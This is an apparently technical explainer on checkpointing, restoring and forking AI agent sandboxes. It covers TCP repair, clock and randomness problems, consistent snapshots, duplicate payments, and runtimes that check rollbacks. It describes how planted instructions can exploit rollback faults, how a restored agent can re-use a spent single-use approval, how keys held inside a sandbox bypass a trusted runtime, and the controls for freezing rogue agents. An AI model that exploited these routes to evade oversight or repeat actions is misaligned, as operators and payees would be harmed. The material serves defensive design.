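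Suppose that the workshop's price script keeps a connection open to the supplier's server. It uses TCP, the protocol that most internet services rely on to deliver data complete and in order. Four values identify the connection: the IP address and the port at each end. (A port is a number that tells the kernel which program the data is for.)

Each kernel numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random value. The receiving kernel acknowledges what has arrived, and the sending kernel keeps a copy of the rest in case it has to send it again. If both ends had started from zero, their state when the operator freezes the script might be:

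| | Sandbox | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Bytes that the other end has acknowledged | 4,200 | 9,000 |
| Bytes kept for resending | 800 | None |
| Bytes received that the program hasn't read yet | 300 | None |

Both kernels also store settings that they negotiated at the start, such as the largest packet each accepts.

### How Linux rebuilds a connection

A snapshot of a whole virtual machine already includes the sandbox's side of the connection, but CRIU has to get it from the host's kernel. Corbet (2012), in *TCP connection repair*, describes the feature that makes this possible, which Linux gained in version 3.5. In *repair mode*, a program with network administration rights can read and change a socket (the kernel's record of one end of a connection) without sending any packets. Together with CRIU's *TCP connection*, Corbet's article gives these steps:

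1. CRIU blocks packets from the supplier. If one arrived after the socket had gone, the kernel would reply with a reset, a packet that ends the connection.
2. CRIU puts the socket into repair mode and reads the sequence numbers, the negotiated settings, the 800 unacknowledged bytes and the 300 unread ones.
3. It closes the socket, and the kernel deletes it without notifying the supplier.
4. To restore the connection, CRIU creates a new socket in repair mode, gives it the old address and port, and sets the saved sequence numbers.
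5. It marks the connection as established, again without contacting the supplier, and puts the settings and the saved data back.
6. It removes the block and takes the socket out of repair mode. The kernel then sends a small packet, a window probe, to restart the traffic.

CRIU also restores a timestamp counter, because TCP packets can carry timestamps that must not go backwards and the new host's counter may be lower than the old one's. If all of this works, the only difference at the supplier's server is a delay.

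The operator has to request this with an option. Another option restores the sockets as closed, so the program gets an error and can reconnect. This is better for most agents, because reconnecting takes little effort and problems with a half-working connection are hard to diagnose.

### How the network finds a moved address

The restored connection needs its old IP address. If CRIU restores the script on another host, the operator has to move the address there too.

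Machines on a local network keep a table that links each IP address to the hardware address of a network card. When a guest moves, the destination host can broadcast an announcement (a gratuitous ARP) that the guest's IP address now belongs to the host's card, and the other machines update their tables. Clark and colleagues used this method when they moved virtual machines between Xen hosts. If the guest keeps its hardware address, only the network switches need to learn its new location, which they do from the first packet it sends. In a cloud, the provider's network software records which host runs each guest and updates that record when the guest moves.

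An announcement doesn't help if the sandbox gets a new IP address. The supplier's kernel identifies the connection by its original source and destination IP addresses and ports, so it treats packets from a new address as unrelated.

### When the supplier's server gives up

How long a connection survives depends partly on what the operator froze. If it was only a container, the host's kernel still acknowledges incoming data and answers checks on idle connections, so the TCP connection can stay open even though the script isn't reading anything. A paused virtual machine doesn't respond, because its own kernel has stopped too.

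TCP has no time limit for idle connections. Many programs ask the kernel to check them. By default, Linux starts checking after two hours, sends up to nine probes 75 seconds apart, and closes the connection if none is answered, after a total of about 2 hours and 11 minutes.

The limit is shorter if the supplier has sent a price that the paused machine can't acknowledge. On a fast connection, Linux waits about 0.2 seconds, resends the data, and doubles the wait each time up to a maximum of 120 seconds. By default it gives up after resending 15 times. The 16 waits add up to 924.6 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

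The supplier's web server may close an idle connection after a minute, and a firewall along the way may delete its record of the connection after a few minutes. When the script next sends something, the supplier's kernel usually replies with a reset and the script gets an error. If a firewall silently drops the packets instead, the script may wait several minutes before it gets an error.

### Why a rollback breaks the connection

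The sequence numbers at both ends of a network connection still match after a brief pause, but not after a rollback, even if neither end has timed out.

Suppose the operator takes a snapshot in the state shown above and lets the script run on. The script sends another 3,000 bytes, for a total of 8,000, and the supplier's total rises to 20,000. The operator then restores the snapshot. The sandbox's kernel numbers its next bytes from 5,000, so the supplier's kernel discards them as repeats. The sandbox's kernel is also waiting for the supplier's byte 9,000, but the supplier's kernel deleted its copy when the sandbox first acknowledged it, so the connection is stuck.

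Worse, if the script sends more than 3,000 new bytes, the supplier's kernel may discard the first 3,000 and accept the rest as a continuation of the old data. The CRIU manual cautions against leaving the original process running after a save, partly because the process can change its TCP connections, and a later restore may then fail.

Encryption prevents the supplier from acting on such a mixture, but it doesn't keep the connection open. TLS, which protects most internet traffic, encrypts data in numbered records. The keys and record numbers still match after a pause of a few seconds, but after a rollback the sandbox's software uses old record numbers, so the supplier's software can't verify the records and closes the connection.

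Forks have the same problem. In *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021) point out that TCP and TLS assume that each client is a single machine with a single identity. Setting up new connections after every restore solves this but can add a significant delay. Brooker (2022) suggests research into faster ways to re-establish secure connections, and into proxies and protocols designed for cloned machines.

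### What sandbox products drop on resume

Google Cloud closes a Pod's connections to other machines when it restores a GKE snapshot. The Pod gets a new IP address and hostname, and loses any custom routes and firewall rules. Connections within the Pod keep working, and servers inside it can still accept new connections. The workshop's preview server would therefore keep running, but anyone viewing the page would have to reconnect.

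AWS includes open connections in its Lambda MicroVM snapshots but tells customers to check them and reconnect where necessary. Connections made through AWS's programming libraries usually reconnect automatically. Vercel's sandbox snapshots contain only files, so a restore does not bring back open connections or the running scripts that used them.

Operators who use Firecracker directly have to set up the network themselves. Firecracker's documentation doesn't guarantee that connections survive a restore, and two machines restored from one snapshot start with the same IP address. Firecracker recommends putting each copy in a separate network namespace (an isolated set of network devices on the host) and translating its address into a unique one.

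### Clocks after a restore

A computer keeps a *wall clock*, which gives the date and time, and a *monotonic clock*, which only counts forward and which programs use to measure delays. In Linux, the wall clock is the monotonic clock plus an offset.

According to an older edition of Firecracker's documentation, a restored guest's wall clock continues from the moment of the snapshot. If the workshop saves its sandbox at 18:00 and restores it at 08:00, its clock still shows 18:00 until someone corrects it. The agent may then use an access token that expired at 19:00. It may also reject a security certificate that the supplier renewed overnight, because the certificate's start time appears to be in the future. On GKE, the wall clock jumps to the current time. The token has still expired, but the agent's software can detect that it needs a new one.

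Many operators pass keys to programs in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. These keys can be hard to replace after a restore. Google Cloud warns that GKE can't reliably find and replace environment variables in restored memory. GKE puts the new values in a separate file, and the program will keep using the old key unless it reads that file.

When the monotonic clock jumps forward, all the retries, timeouts and scheduled jobs that were due in those 14 hours go off together. A script that checks prices once a minute might run once, or 840 times if its scheduler makes up for missed runs.

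Firecracker had a bug that caused this jump on some hosts with newer kernels, and Firecracker 1.16.0 fixed it in June 2026. Operators can now request the jump with the `clock_realtime` option. This corrects the date, but because the two clocks are linked, it also makes timers go off early. Correcting only the wall clock from inside the guest avoids this.

*How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes how Prisma, which hosts applications in Firecracker microVMs, corrects a guest's clock. A small program in the guest reads the guest's wall clock, the host's time, and the guest's wall clock again, then adjusts the guest's clock by the difference. The readings take microseconds and need no network traffic. Prisma's software prevents the host from suspending the microVM between readings, because a pause there would make the correction wrong.

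Machines that are never paused also need their clocks corrected. In a test of about six hours, a guest's clock drifted by 13.75 milliseconds an hour, or one second in about 73 hours. Orlenko considers restored machines the easier case because the operator can correct the clock during the restore.

### Locks that outlast their owners

Programs use locks to avoid changing the same data at the same time. A lock on a local file is fairly simple to restore. CRIU can recreate it, but according to its manual, this is safe only if no process outside the snapshot uses the lock.

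Locks shared between machines usually expire, so that a crashed program can't block everyone else forever. But a pause can outlast the lock. Suppose two of the workshop's agents, A and B, update an order list on a storage service, and a separate lock service gives out a lock that lasts 30 seconds. With each lock it also issues a number, which is always higher than the one before:

| Time | Event |
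|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A gets the lock with number 33 |
| 10:00:05 | A checks that its lock is valid, and the operator freezes A just before it writes |
| 10:00:30 | A's lock expires |
| 10:00:40 | B gets the lock with number 34 |
| 10:00:45 | B writes to the list, and the storage service records 34 as the highest number so far |
| 10:05:00 | The operator resumes A, which sends its write with number 33 |
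| 10:05:01 | The storage service rejects the write because 33 is lower than 34 |

Without the numbers, A would overwrite B's order. Checking the lock more often wouldn't prevent this, because the operator can always freeze A between the check and the write. A's own clock wouldn't help either, since it may have stopped during the pause.

The storage service has to check the numbers. It will still accept a late write from A that arrives after B has read the list but before B has written to it, because it hasn't yet received number 34. B can prevent this by registering its number with the service before it reads anything.

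This method doesn't protect against forks. If the operator copies A while it holds the lock, both copies have number 33, and the storage service can't tell them apart. A copy should therefore give up its locks and request new ones before it writes.

### Random numbers that repeat

A random-number generator updates a stored state after each number, so two copies of that state produce the same sequence. A fork therefore duplicates future random numbers as well as existing ones.

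Suppose the workshop forks its agent to order parts from the same supplier in two different ways. Each copy creates a random order number, which the supplier uses to recognise accidental repeats. If both copies create the same number, the supplier may treat the second order as a repeat and ignore it, even if it is for different parts. Brooker and colleagues describe similar failures in databases and logs. They also note that programs often add random delays to their retries to avoid overloading a server, but this doesn't work if all the copies choose the same delays.

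Encryption is the most serious case. Several common methods combine a message *P* with a stream of bits *K*, computed from a secret key and a number called a nonce. The result is *P* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If two forks use the same key and nonce for the messages *P*₁ and *P*₂, an eavesdropper can combine the results:

(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

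If two messages are encrypted with the same secret stream, combining the encrypted messages cancels the stream out, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other without the key. For one widely used method, the US standards body NIST requires the chance of such a repeat to be no more than 1 in 2³² (about 4 billion), but a fork can make it certain.

A rollback can repeat random numbers even with only one machine running, because the agent may have already used the numbers that the restored machine generates next. Firecracker's older documentation describes resuming the same state more than once as insecure unless something restores uniqueness. It describes a restore as safe if the original stopped permanently after the snapshot and only one copy ever resumes.

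### The generation identifier

A restored guest needs a way to detect that it is a copy. In 2012, Microsoft introduced the *virtual machine generation identifier*, a random 128-bit value that its hypervisor places in the guest's memory. According to the UAPI Group's specification, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the value changes when someone restores a snapshot or clones the machine. It stays the same through a pause, restart or live migration, because there is still only one machine with that history.

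Brooker and colleagues compared the identifier with two additions they proposed for Linux. The first would let a program mark memory for the system to erase before a snapshot. A random-number generator would get a new seed when it detected that its state had been erased, and a program could mark the memory holding its keys to keep them out of the snapshot. The second was a counter that would increase after each restore. Programs would acknowledge the new value, so the operator could wait for all of them to react before giving the machine any work.

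These precautions add too little delay to justify skipping them. In tests, getting a new seed from the kernel took 11 microseconds, and checking for a restore before each use of a standard random number generator didn't measurably slow the generator.

Linux has since adopted the generation identifier. *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022) explains that the kernel reseeds its own random number generator when the identifier changes, but generators inside programs still repeat their output. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) adds that Linux later gained a way to notify programs of the change. It also calls the kernel's reseeding "slightly racy", because a program might request a random number before the kernel has processed the hypervisor's notification.

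Firecracker provides the identifier, but it mislabelled the device, which kept Linux guests older than version 6.10 from using it properly. Firecracker 1.16.0 fixed this. Firecracker 1.15.0 had added VMClock, a newer device that can notify a guest when its clock has been disrupted. *ptp* (Itazuri, 2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux, adds a counter to VMClock that goes up when a snapshot loads but not after a live migration. Both events require a clock correction, but only a snapshot load requires new identifiers, connections and seeds. In June 2026, Orlenko wrote that guests could use VMClock to detect a disruption but not yet to correct the time.

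The generation identifier is a virtual machine feature, so CRIU doesn't give a restored container a new one. Reseeding also doesn't help if the workshop's agent chooses an order number before the snapshot and sends it afterwards, because both copies send the same number. Brooker and colleagues therefore recommend that a restored machine do nothing visible from outside until it has finished resetting itself. AWS lets customers run their own code when a MicroVM starts, which is a good time to replace identifiers and keys. It also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that works safely with snapshots.

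### Protecting the snapshot file

Programs often keep passwords and keys only in memory so they never reach a disk. A memory snapshot writes them to storage anyway, along with the agent's conversation and any customer data it was handling. Anyone who can read the snapshot can search it for keys and use them without starting the sandbox.

Encrypting a snapshot file helps only if the operator stores the decryption key elsewhere. Otherwise, a thief who gets into the storage can take both. Few people need to read snapshots, so the operator can limit read access to the software that restores sandboxes and log each read. Permission to take snapshots needs similar limits, because someone who can copy a sandbox's memory can get its passwords without logging in.

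Keeping the secrets out of the sandbox is better still. Cloudflare does this with a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the credentials to each outgoing request. A snapshot then can't contain those credentials, and the operator can replace them without changing the restored program's memory. The snapshot may still contain other sensitive material, such as documents the agent has read.

Each snapshot should also have a deletion date, since old copies are easy to forget. GKE lets operators set retention rules for this. Deletion is more complicated when snapshots share data. At Cortex, for example, a later snapshot reuses any memory chunk that hasn't changed. If one of those chunks contains a password, deleting the first snapshot doesn't remove the password while the later snapshot still uses the chunk. The operator has to delete every snapshot that uses the chunk, the chunk itself and any backups.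 The operator should cancel the password in the meantime.

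## Consistency across components and effects that a restore cannot undo

New keys and connections can make one restored machine usable again. When an agent's work involves several machines, their snapshots must also be consistent with one another. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

### When snapshots of several machines fit together

Suppose that the workshop runs two agents on separate machines, a buyer and a bookkeeper, which divide a budget of €1,000 between them. The buyer holds €800 and the bookkeeper €200. The buyer then sends a message that transfers €300 to the bookkeeper. If the operator saves the two machines at slightly different moments, a restore can produce any of these totals:

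| Buyer's snapshot | Bookkeeper's snapshot | Saved in transit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €800, before sending | €500, after receiving | Nothing | €1,300 |
| €500, after sending | €200, before receiving | Nothing | €700 |
| €500, after sending | €200, before receiving | The €300 transfer | €1,000 |

A *consistent global snapshot* is a set of snapshots in which no machine has received a message that no machine has sent. The €1,300 snapshot is inconsistent because it shows the bookkeeper with money that the buyer has not sent. The €700 snapshot is consistent but leaves out a message in transit, so the operator also has to save any such messages.

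Scheduling both machines to save their state at noon doesn't solve the problem, because their clocks differ slightly and a message can cross a data centre in less than a millisecond.

### Chandy and Lamport's markers

Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, found a way to take a consistent snapshot while the programs keep working. It uses a special message, the *marker*, which has no effect on the work itself. Each direction of a connection counts as a separate channel, and every program follows these rules:

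- When a program saves its state, it sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- When a program receives a marker and hasn't saved its state yet, it does so at once and records that channel as empty.
- If it has already saved its state, it records as in transit every message that arrived on that channel between the save and the marker.

Suppose that the bookkeeper starts a snapshot while the transfer is on its way:

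1. The buyer has sent the transfer and has €500 left.
2. The bookkeeper saves its state, €200, and sends a marker to the buyer.
3. The transfer reaches the bookkeeper, which adds the money to its budget. It hasn't received the buyer's marker yet, so it also records the transfer as in transit.
4. The bookkeeper's marker reaches the buyer. The buyer saves its state, €500, records the channel from the bookkeeper as empty, and sends a marker back.
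5. The buyer's marker reaches the bookkeeper, which closes its record of the channel.

The snapshot records balances of €500 and €200 and a €300 transfer still in transit. After a restore, the operator's software delivers the transfer again, so the balances add up to the correct total of €1,000.

If the buyer starts the snapshot before it sends the transfer, it records a balance of €800, sends its marker and then sends the money. The marker arrives first, so the bookkeeper records €200 before the money comes in. This works only if the channel delivers messages in order. If the transfer overtook the marker, the bookkeeper would record €500 and the total would again be €1,300. The channel must also deliver every message eventually, because the snapshot can't finish if a marker gets lost. A single working TCP connection meets both conditions, but several connections used at once, or a message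 queue that can reorder messages, may not.

The snapshot can show a combination of states that never existed at any one moment. Suppose the buyer saves its state at 10:00:00 and sends a request at 10:00:01. The bookkeeper sends a message at 10:00:02 and receives the buyer's marker at 10:00:03, ahead of the request. In the snapshot, the bookkeeper has sent its message and the buyer hasn't yet sent its request. That combination never occurred, but it could have if the buyer had been a little slower, so both programs can continue from it.

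The main drawback for an operator is that every program has to take part. A harness, or a proxy in front of it, could send and record markers for an agent that doesn't support them, but the supplier's server won't take part.

### Stopping everything first

The operator can instead pause all the machines, save them, and resume none until the last one has paused. A paused machine can't send anything, so no other machine can receive a message that is missing from the sender's snapshot. This works whether or not the channels keep messages in order.

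The operator also has to handle messages in transit. One way is to block new messages and wait for the old ones to arrive before pausing the machines. This requires a way to know that the channels are empty, such as comparing the number of messages sent and received. If the operator pauses without waiting, the channels must keep a copy of each unacknowledged message and resend it after the restore, as TCP does.

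This method makes every machine wait for the slowest. If the operator saves agents only between commands, so that each conversation matches its files, one agent's five-minute build holds up all the others. The method is still better for a handful of agents, since it needs no change to their programs and a short pause rarely matters. Markers make more sense for a large group that exchanges messages constantly.

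*A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls both methods coordinated. In uncoordinated methods, each machine saves itself on its own schedule. No machine has to wait for another, but after a crash the operator has to find a set of snapshots that match. If the bookkeeper's latest snapshot includes a transfer that the buyer hadn't yet sent in its own latest snapshot, the bookkeeper has to go back to an earlier one. That may undo the sending of a message that the buyer has already received, so the buyer has to go back too. In the worst case both end up at the beginning, which engineers call the *domino effect*.

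### The output commit problem

Everything so far assumes that the operator can restore every machine that exchanged messages, but it can't restore the bank, the supplier's server or a person who has read an email. The *output commit problem* is deciding when a system that may roll back can safely send something to the outside world. The system must first save enough state that it will never have to return to a point before the action. Otherwise, it could pay for parts and then resume from a point before it decided to buy them.

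The simplest solution is to take a snapshot before each outward action. Keeping an older snapshot and logging every unpredictable event since then, such as the arrival of a message, often involves less overhead. An ordinary program that gets the same inputs in the same order will reach the same state again. Elnozahy and colleagues call this method log-based recovery. In an agent, the main unpredictable events are the model's replies, so the harness has to save each reply before it runs the commands in it. Crab does much the same by holding back a reply until the snapshot is ready. With either method, outward actions have to wait until the reply or snapshot has been saved.

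The harness can still crash between making a payment and recording it. If it pays first, it may pay twice after a restore, and if it records the payment first, it may skip one that never went out.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), who are a different group from Crab's developers, tried both orders in 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources such as servers. They always caused a failure between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers chose the worst possible moment for the failure. But they confirm that changing the order doesn't solve the problem, and that the service receiving the request has to help.

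### Why idempotency keys can fail with a model

Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. Suppose that an ordinary program pays for order 42:

1. The program creates the key 7f3a and saves it with the order.
2. It asks the bank to pay €500 under that key. The bank pays, and stores the key with the result.
3. The program crashes before the bank's answer arrives.
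4. The operator restores the program, which reads the saved key and sends the same request.
5. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without paying again.

In an agent, the model may write the whole request, including the key. If the snapshot dates from before the model's reply, the restored agent calls the model again, and the model generates a new key, say c219. The bank has no request under c219, so it pays another €500. The same order now has two keys, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. A fork can cause the opposite problem, where different orders share a key.

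In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this in March 2026. They ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and connected it to a simulated bank that checked for repeated keys. The snapshot came after the agent had verified the payment details but before it paid. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore.

The experiment shows convincingly that the problem exists, but ten trials with one model are too few to support the paper's claim that agents "inevitably" make different tool calls after a restore. The explanation also puts a little too much weight on the model, because an ordinary program that created a random key after the snapshot would make the same mistake. A programmer can fix that once by saving the key earlier, but a model writes each request anew and may also change the wording, the amount or the recipient.

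Duplicate actions are common. Zheng, Yang and colleagues examined 12 agent frameworks and found user reports or official warnings about problems with tool calls and their effects for all of them. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. However, some of the reports concern ordinary retries rather than snapshots.

An operator can avoid much of the risk by having the harness create the key, for example from the order number, and store it where a rollback can't remove it. The key then stays the same however the model phrases its request. The harness still has to match each new request to its order, and if the amount has changed, it should stop and ask a person.

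Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which would give this decision to a second model. A proxy would log every irreversible tool call, and after a restore the second model would compare each new call with the log. If they meant the same thing, the proxy would return the old result. If they differed, it would block the new call until someone explicitly started a separate branch of work. The researchers say that they haven't implemented it and that the second model could misjudge a call or be deliberately deceived. For payments, a fixed rule that compares the order, amount and recipient seems safer.

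### Permissions that come back after a rollback

A rollback can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. Suppose the workshop's owner approves one purchase by giving the agent a single-use code. The agent uses the code, and the operator then restores a snapshot from just before the purchase. The agent now has the code in memory again and no record of having used it.

Whether the code still works depends on the service. A service that checks only the code's digital signature will accept it again, because a signature proves who issued a code but not whether anyone has used it. If the service keeps a list of used codes, it can refuse. In tests by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, a service without such a list accepted both approvals the agent tried to reuse, while a service with a list rejected every attempt. Two attempts are a tiny sample, but the outcome follows directly from the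 design.

The list must survive the rollback. The researchers cite a bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's own database. An operator who rolls back the approval service together with the agent loses the list's protection.

### Restored parts, other parts and the present world

Wu, Li and colleagues describe all these problems with one model, published in August 2026. Let *K* be the set of parts that a snapshot covers. After a rollback, the agent continues from the combination

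(*s*ᵢ for each part *i* in *K*, *r*ⱼ for each other part *j*, *W*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the saved state of a restored part, *r*ⱼ is the current state of an unrestored part, and *W* is the current state of the outside world. An unrestored part may have kept running or restarted from nothing, so these states may never have existed together, even if the restore reproduces every saved byte.

For example, the workshop's agent corrects a price list, checks it, and notes in the conversation that the list has passed. If the operator then restores only the files, the old errors return but the note stays. The note records a real check, but of the corrected list rather than the restored one.

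The researchers call a recovery safe if it preserves *execution continuity*, meaning that everything the agent retains after the rollback is consistent with some possible run that had no rollback. The price list example violates this because no uninterrupted run could reach that state. A rollback can also restore a valid state from which the next step is wrong. For example, an agent that has already made a payment may return to the point just after the approval and pay again.

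From this model, Wu, Li and colleagues derive five ways in which a rollback can fail:

| Failure | Example | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot omits some of the agent's own state | The conversation returns, but the new price list doesn't | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The note that the list has passed is newer than the list | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The agent sends a confidential order to someone who has left the supplier | 11.4% |
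| A repeated step has a different result | A second random check of the prices misses an error that the first one found | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost its record of an outside action | The agent pays the same invoice twice | 2.3% |

They also showed that someone with influence over an agent's instructions or tools could exploit such failures without altering a snapshot. In three demonstrations, an agent released software that still contained malicious code, forwarded mail from the wrong mailbox and paid an invoice twice.

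### How five systems performed

The percentages come from 347 recorded tasks, 241 from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes database work and a simulated household. Wu, Li and colleagues ran every task in five systems, for 1,735 runs, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. In each run they restored one randomly chosen snapshot with the system's own restore function and checked which failures occurred.

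LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the task. The agents Hermes and Cline save project files and can restore some or all of the conversation. E2B saves the sandbox's disk and memory. Their results, as shares of each system's 347 runs, were:

| System | State omitted | Different moments | World changed | Different result | Lost record |
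|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

Saving the whole sandbox prevented both kinds of internal failure, which is a strong argument for taking snapshots at the hypervisor level. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the operator must save it too. Hermes and Cline did badly on timing because they can restore files and conversation to different points, which Cline users can choose to do.

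The researchers point out that the numbers don't rank the systems by security, because the systems take snapshots at different times. CrewAI, for example, had no failures caused by changes in the outside world because it took its snapshots before the agent had learned anything about that world.

The overall rates include many ordinary recovery faults because the researchers defined security-relevant state very broadly, as any state whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome. But they turned a sample of 30 failures into attacks, and all 30 worked, which suggests that someone who can plant instructions for the agent could often exploit these faults.

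Repeated steps had different results in two thirds of the runs, mainly because models vary from run to run even without a restore. This variation becomes dangerous if an approval or test result from the old run still counts for the new one, or if someone can keep rolling back until a check passes.

The 2.3% figure for lost records is probably much too low for the workshop's agent. Most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or simulations, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. An agent that places orders all day would have many more opportunities to repeat one.

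The researchers also found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them. "Now" appeared 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent notes that the current price is acceptable, the note may be false after a restore. A harness can reduce this risk by recording the actual price, time and file version.

### Delaying or reversing outward actions

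An operator can hold outward actions in a queue until a rollback is unlikely. If the workshop's agent writes an email at 10:00 and the harness sends it at 10:30, the operator has half an hour to roll back without anyone outside noticing. The delay matters little for an email, but it doesn't work for a reservation if the agent needs the supplier's answer before it can continue. Once the message has left the queue, a rollback can't unsend it.

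Some actions can be undone by an opposite action, such as cancelling a reservation after making it. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such *compensating actions* in a database proxy of the kind described earlier to reverse an agent's changes during a rollback. The proxy saves the old contents of the affected rows in the same database transaction as the change, so either both happen or neither does.

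This made system and database administration tasks take only 1 to 3% longer. The greater drawback is that the proxy rejects any request it can't reverse. Engineers also have to write the reversal rules separately for each service, and the prototype covers only certain database operations.

The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. Suppose the workshop has 40 motors in stock and the agent wrongly changes the number to 35. An employee then sells two, which leaves 33 in the database. Restoring the saved value gives 40, but the correct number is 38. A compensating action doesn't undo the original action either. A refund returns the money, but both payments stay on the statement, and the recipient of an email still has it after an apology.

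### Records that no rollback erases

A rollback is less dangerous if the operator records permissions and outward actions in any database that the rollback doesn't restore.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that sits between the agent and its tools and decides which requests to allow. If the operator revokes a permission after a snapshot, the revocation still applies after a restore. A fork doesn't inherit revoked, expired or limited-use permissions, so two copies can't each use the same one-time approval.

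The system also records each outward action before starting it. If the machine crashes when it may already have sent the request, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the request, because the action may have happened even though no answer arrived. If the service lets the system look up the request, the system can find out what happened. Otherwise, the task may have to wait for a person. For the workshop, this means an occasional late order instead of a double one, which is usually better. Zhang claims only to keep an accurate account of outside effects, not to undo them.

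### Checking an operation before it takes effect

A record of past authorisations doesn't by itself show whether a particular rollback is safe. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that decides this exactly within a formal model. The method also covers *merging*, which combines two branches of work into one.

Their example is a school whose agent is allowed to buy one laptop. The agent reserves the budget and saves a snapshot. The school then approves one purchase, the agent chooses supplier R, and the payment to R is authorised. Next, the agent asks to restore the snapshot, look at supplier L, and merge that work into the current purchase. The restored files show neither the approval nor the payment. Software that relied on those files might ask the school for a second approval, or buy from L as well.

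The *trusted runtime*, a program between the agent and its tools, keeps a record that the agent can't change. It checks the request as follows:

1. It works out from its own record which tool calls would remain and which results the school still requires. It ignores the agent's account of what has happened.
2. It matches calls that refer to the same action. The approval step in the restored branch therefore reuses the approval that the school has already given.
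3. It lists every order of calls that could complete the task and removes those that break the school's policy.
4. It removes any order that could, partway through, leave a required result with no permitted way to finish. Each removal can make another order unsafe, so it repeats this step until nothing changes.
5. If no order is left, it rejects the request and returns a proof that other software can verify. Otherwise it allows exactly the orders that remain.

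Let *r* stand for the reservation, *a* for the approval, *p*ᴸ and *p*ᴿ for the possible payments to L and R, and *s* for the shipment. The school permits the sequences *r a p*ᴸ *s* and *r a p*ᴿ *s*, and any beginning of either. After the payment to R, the record is *r a p*ᴿ. A payment to L would make it *r a p*ᴿ *p*ᴸ, which isn't the beginning of a permitted sequence, so the runtime won't authorise that payment.

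The fourth step is necessary because two plans that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a software team needs to keep two kinds of release possible. A normal release requires approval and then deployment, while an emergency release starts with deployment, followed by a report. If the runtime allows deployment first, the team can no longer make a normal release, because approval would come too late, but if it requires approval first, the team can't make an emergency release. The checker removes the emergency order, finds that a required result can no longer be completed, removes the normal order too, and rejects the combination.

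An agent can't get around this by proposing a workflow that does less. If it drops supplier L while the school still requires that option, the runtime rejects the change, even though every remaining call obeys the policy. Only the school can agree to drop the option. If a tool call goes through while the checker is working, the runtime discards the checker's result and checks again.

The checker took at most 53 milliseconds on accepted requests with 2 to 128 results. The time can grow quickly if calls may happen in any order. The published timings cover at most 720 possible orders, the number for six such calls, while ten calls have more than 3.6 million. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the core of the method, and Zheng, Song and colleagues prove the rest on paper.

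### What the exact checker assumes

The proofs depend above all on every tool call passing through the trusted runtime. If the workshop's price script can use its own key to place an order directly on the supplier's server, the order never enters the record, and the checker may approve a rollback that leads to a second order. The operator therefore has to keep keys out of the sandbox and block every route from it to the network except the one through the runtime. The guarantee would have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 only if they had been unable to reach the network any other way.

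The runtime also needs a finite list of the calls a task may make, the orders in which they may occur and the results that count as completion. A school or workshop can write such a list for purchases, but writing one for a coding agent is much harder because the agent's next shell command could do almost anything.

Finally, the runtime has to update its record and its rules in a single step that survives a crash, and outside services have to detect repeated requests or let the runtime look up earlier ones. If the bank does neither, the runtime can confirm that it authorised only one payment, but not whether the bank made it.

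## Pausing and preserving agents during a security incident

An operator can kill or suspend an agent that is doing harm. Both stop the agent's activity in its current environment, but killing it destroys its memory, which may hold the only copy of some evidence, such as keys the agent had obtained or a program it ran without saving to disk. Suspending it preserves the memory as long as the machine stays on. A snapshot saves a copy that investigators can study on an isolated machine, even after the operator deletes the original.

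Killing an agent is rarely much faster than freezing it from the host, but many tools are designed to kill it. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a commercial "AI Kill Switch" that terminates an agent, blocks it from restarting and cuts off its network access. A team that wants the agent's memory would have to copy it before using the switch.

Other tools have separate commands for these options, and operators need to know what each one does. *Control Channel*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the commands for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. "Cancel" ends a task, and "drain" lets the test cases in progress finish. "Pause" stops new work, but cases in progress keep running unless the operator adds an option to hold them, so a harmful case could continue after the pause.

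### An order for the first minutes

Suppose the workshop's agent has started sending customers' addresses to a server that nobody recognises. A workable order is:

1. Cut the sandbox's network access from outside and cancel the agent's keys.
2. Freeze the sandbox and the harness.
3. Take a snapshot and save the logs.
4. Look for remote jobs and other copies of the agent.
5. Decide what to delete and what to restart.

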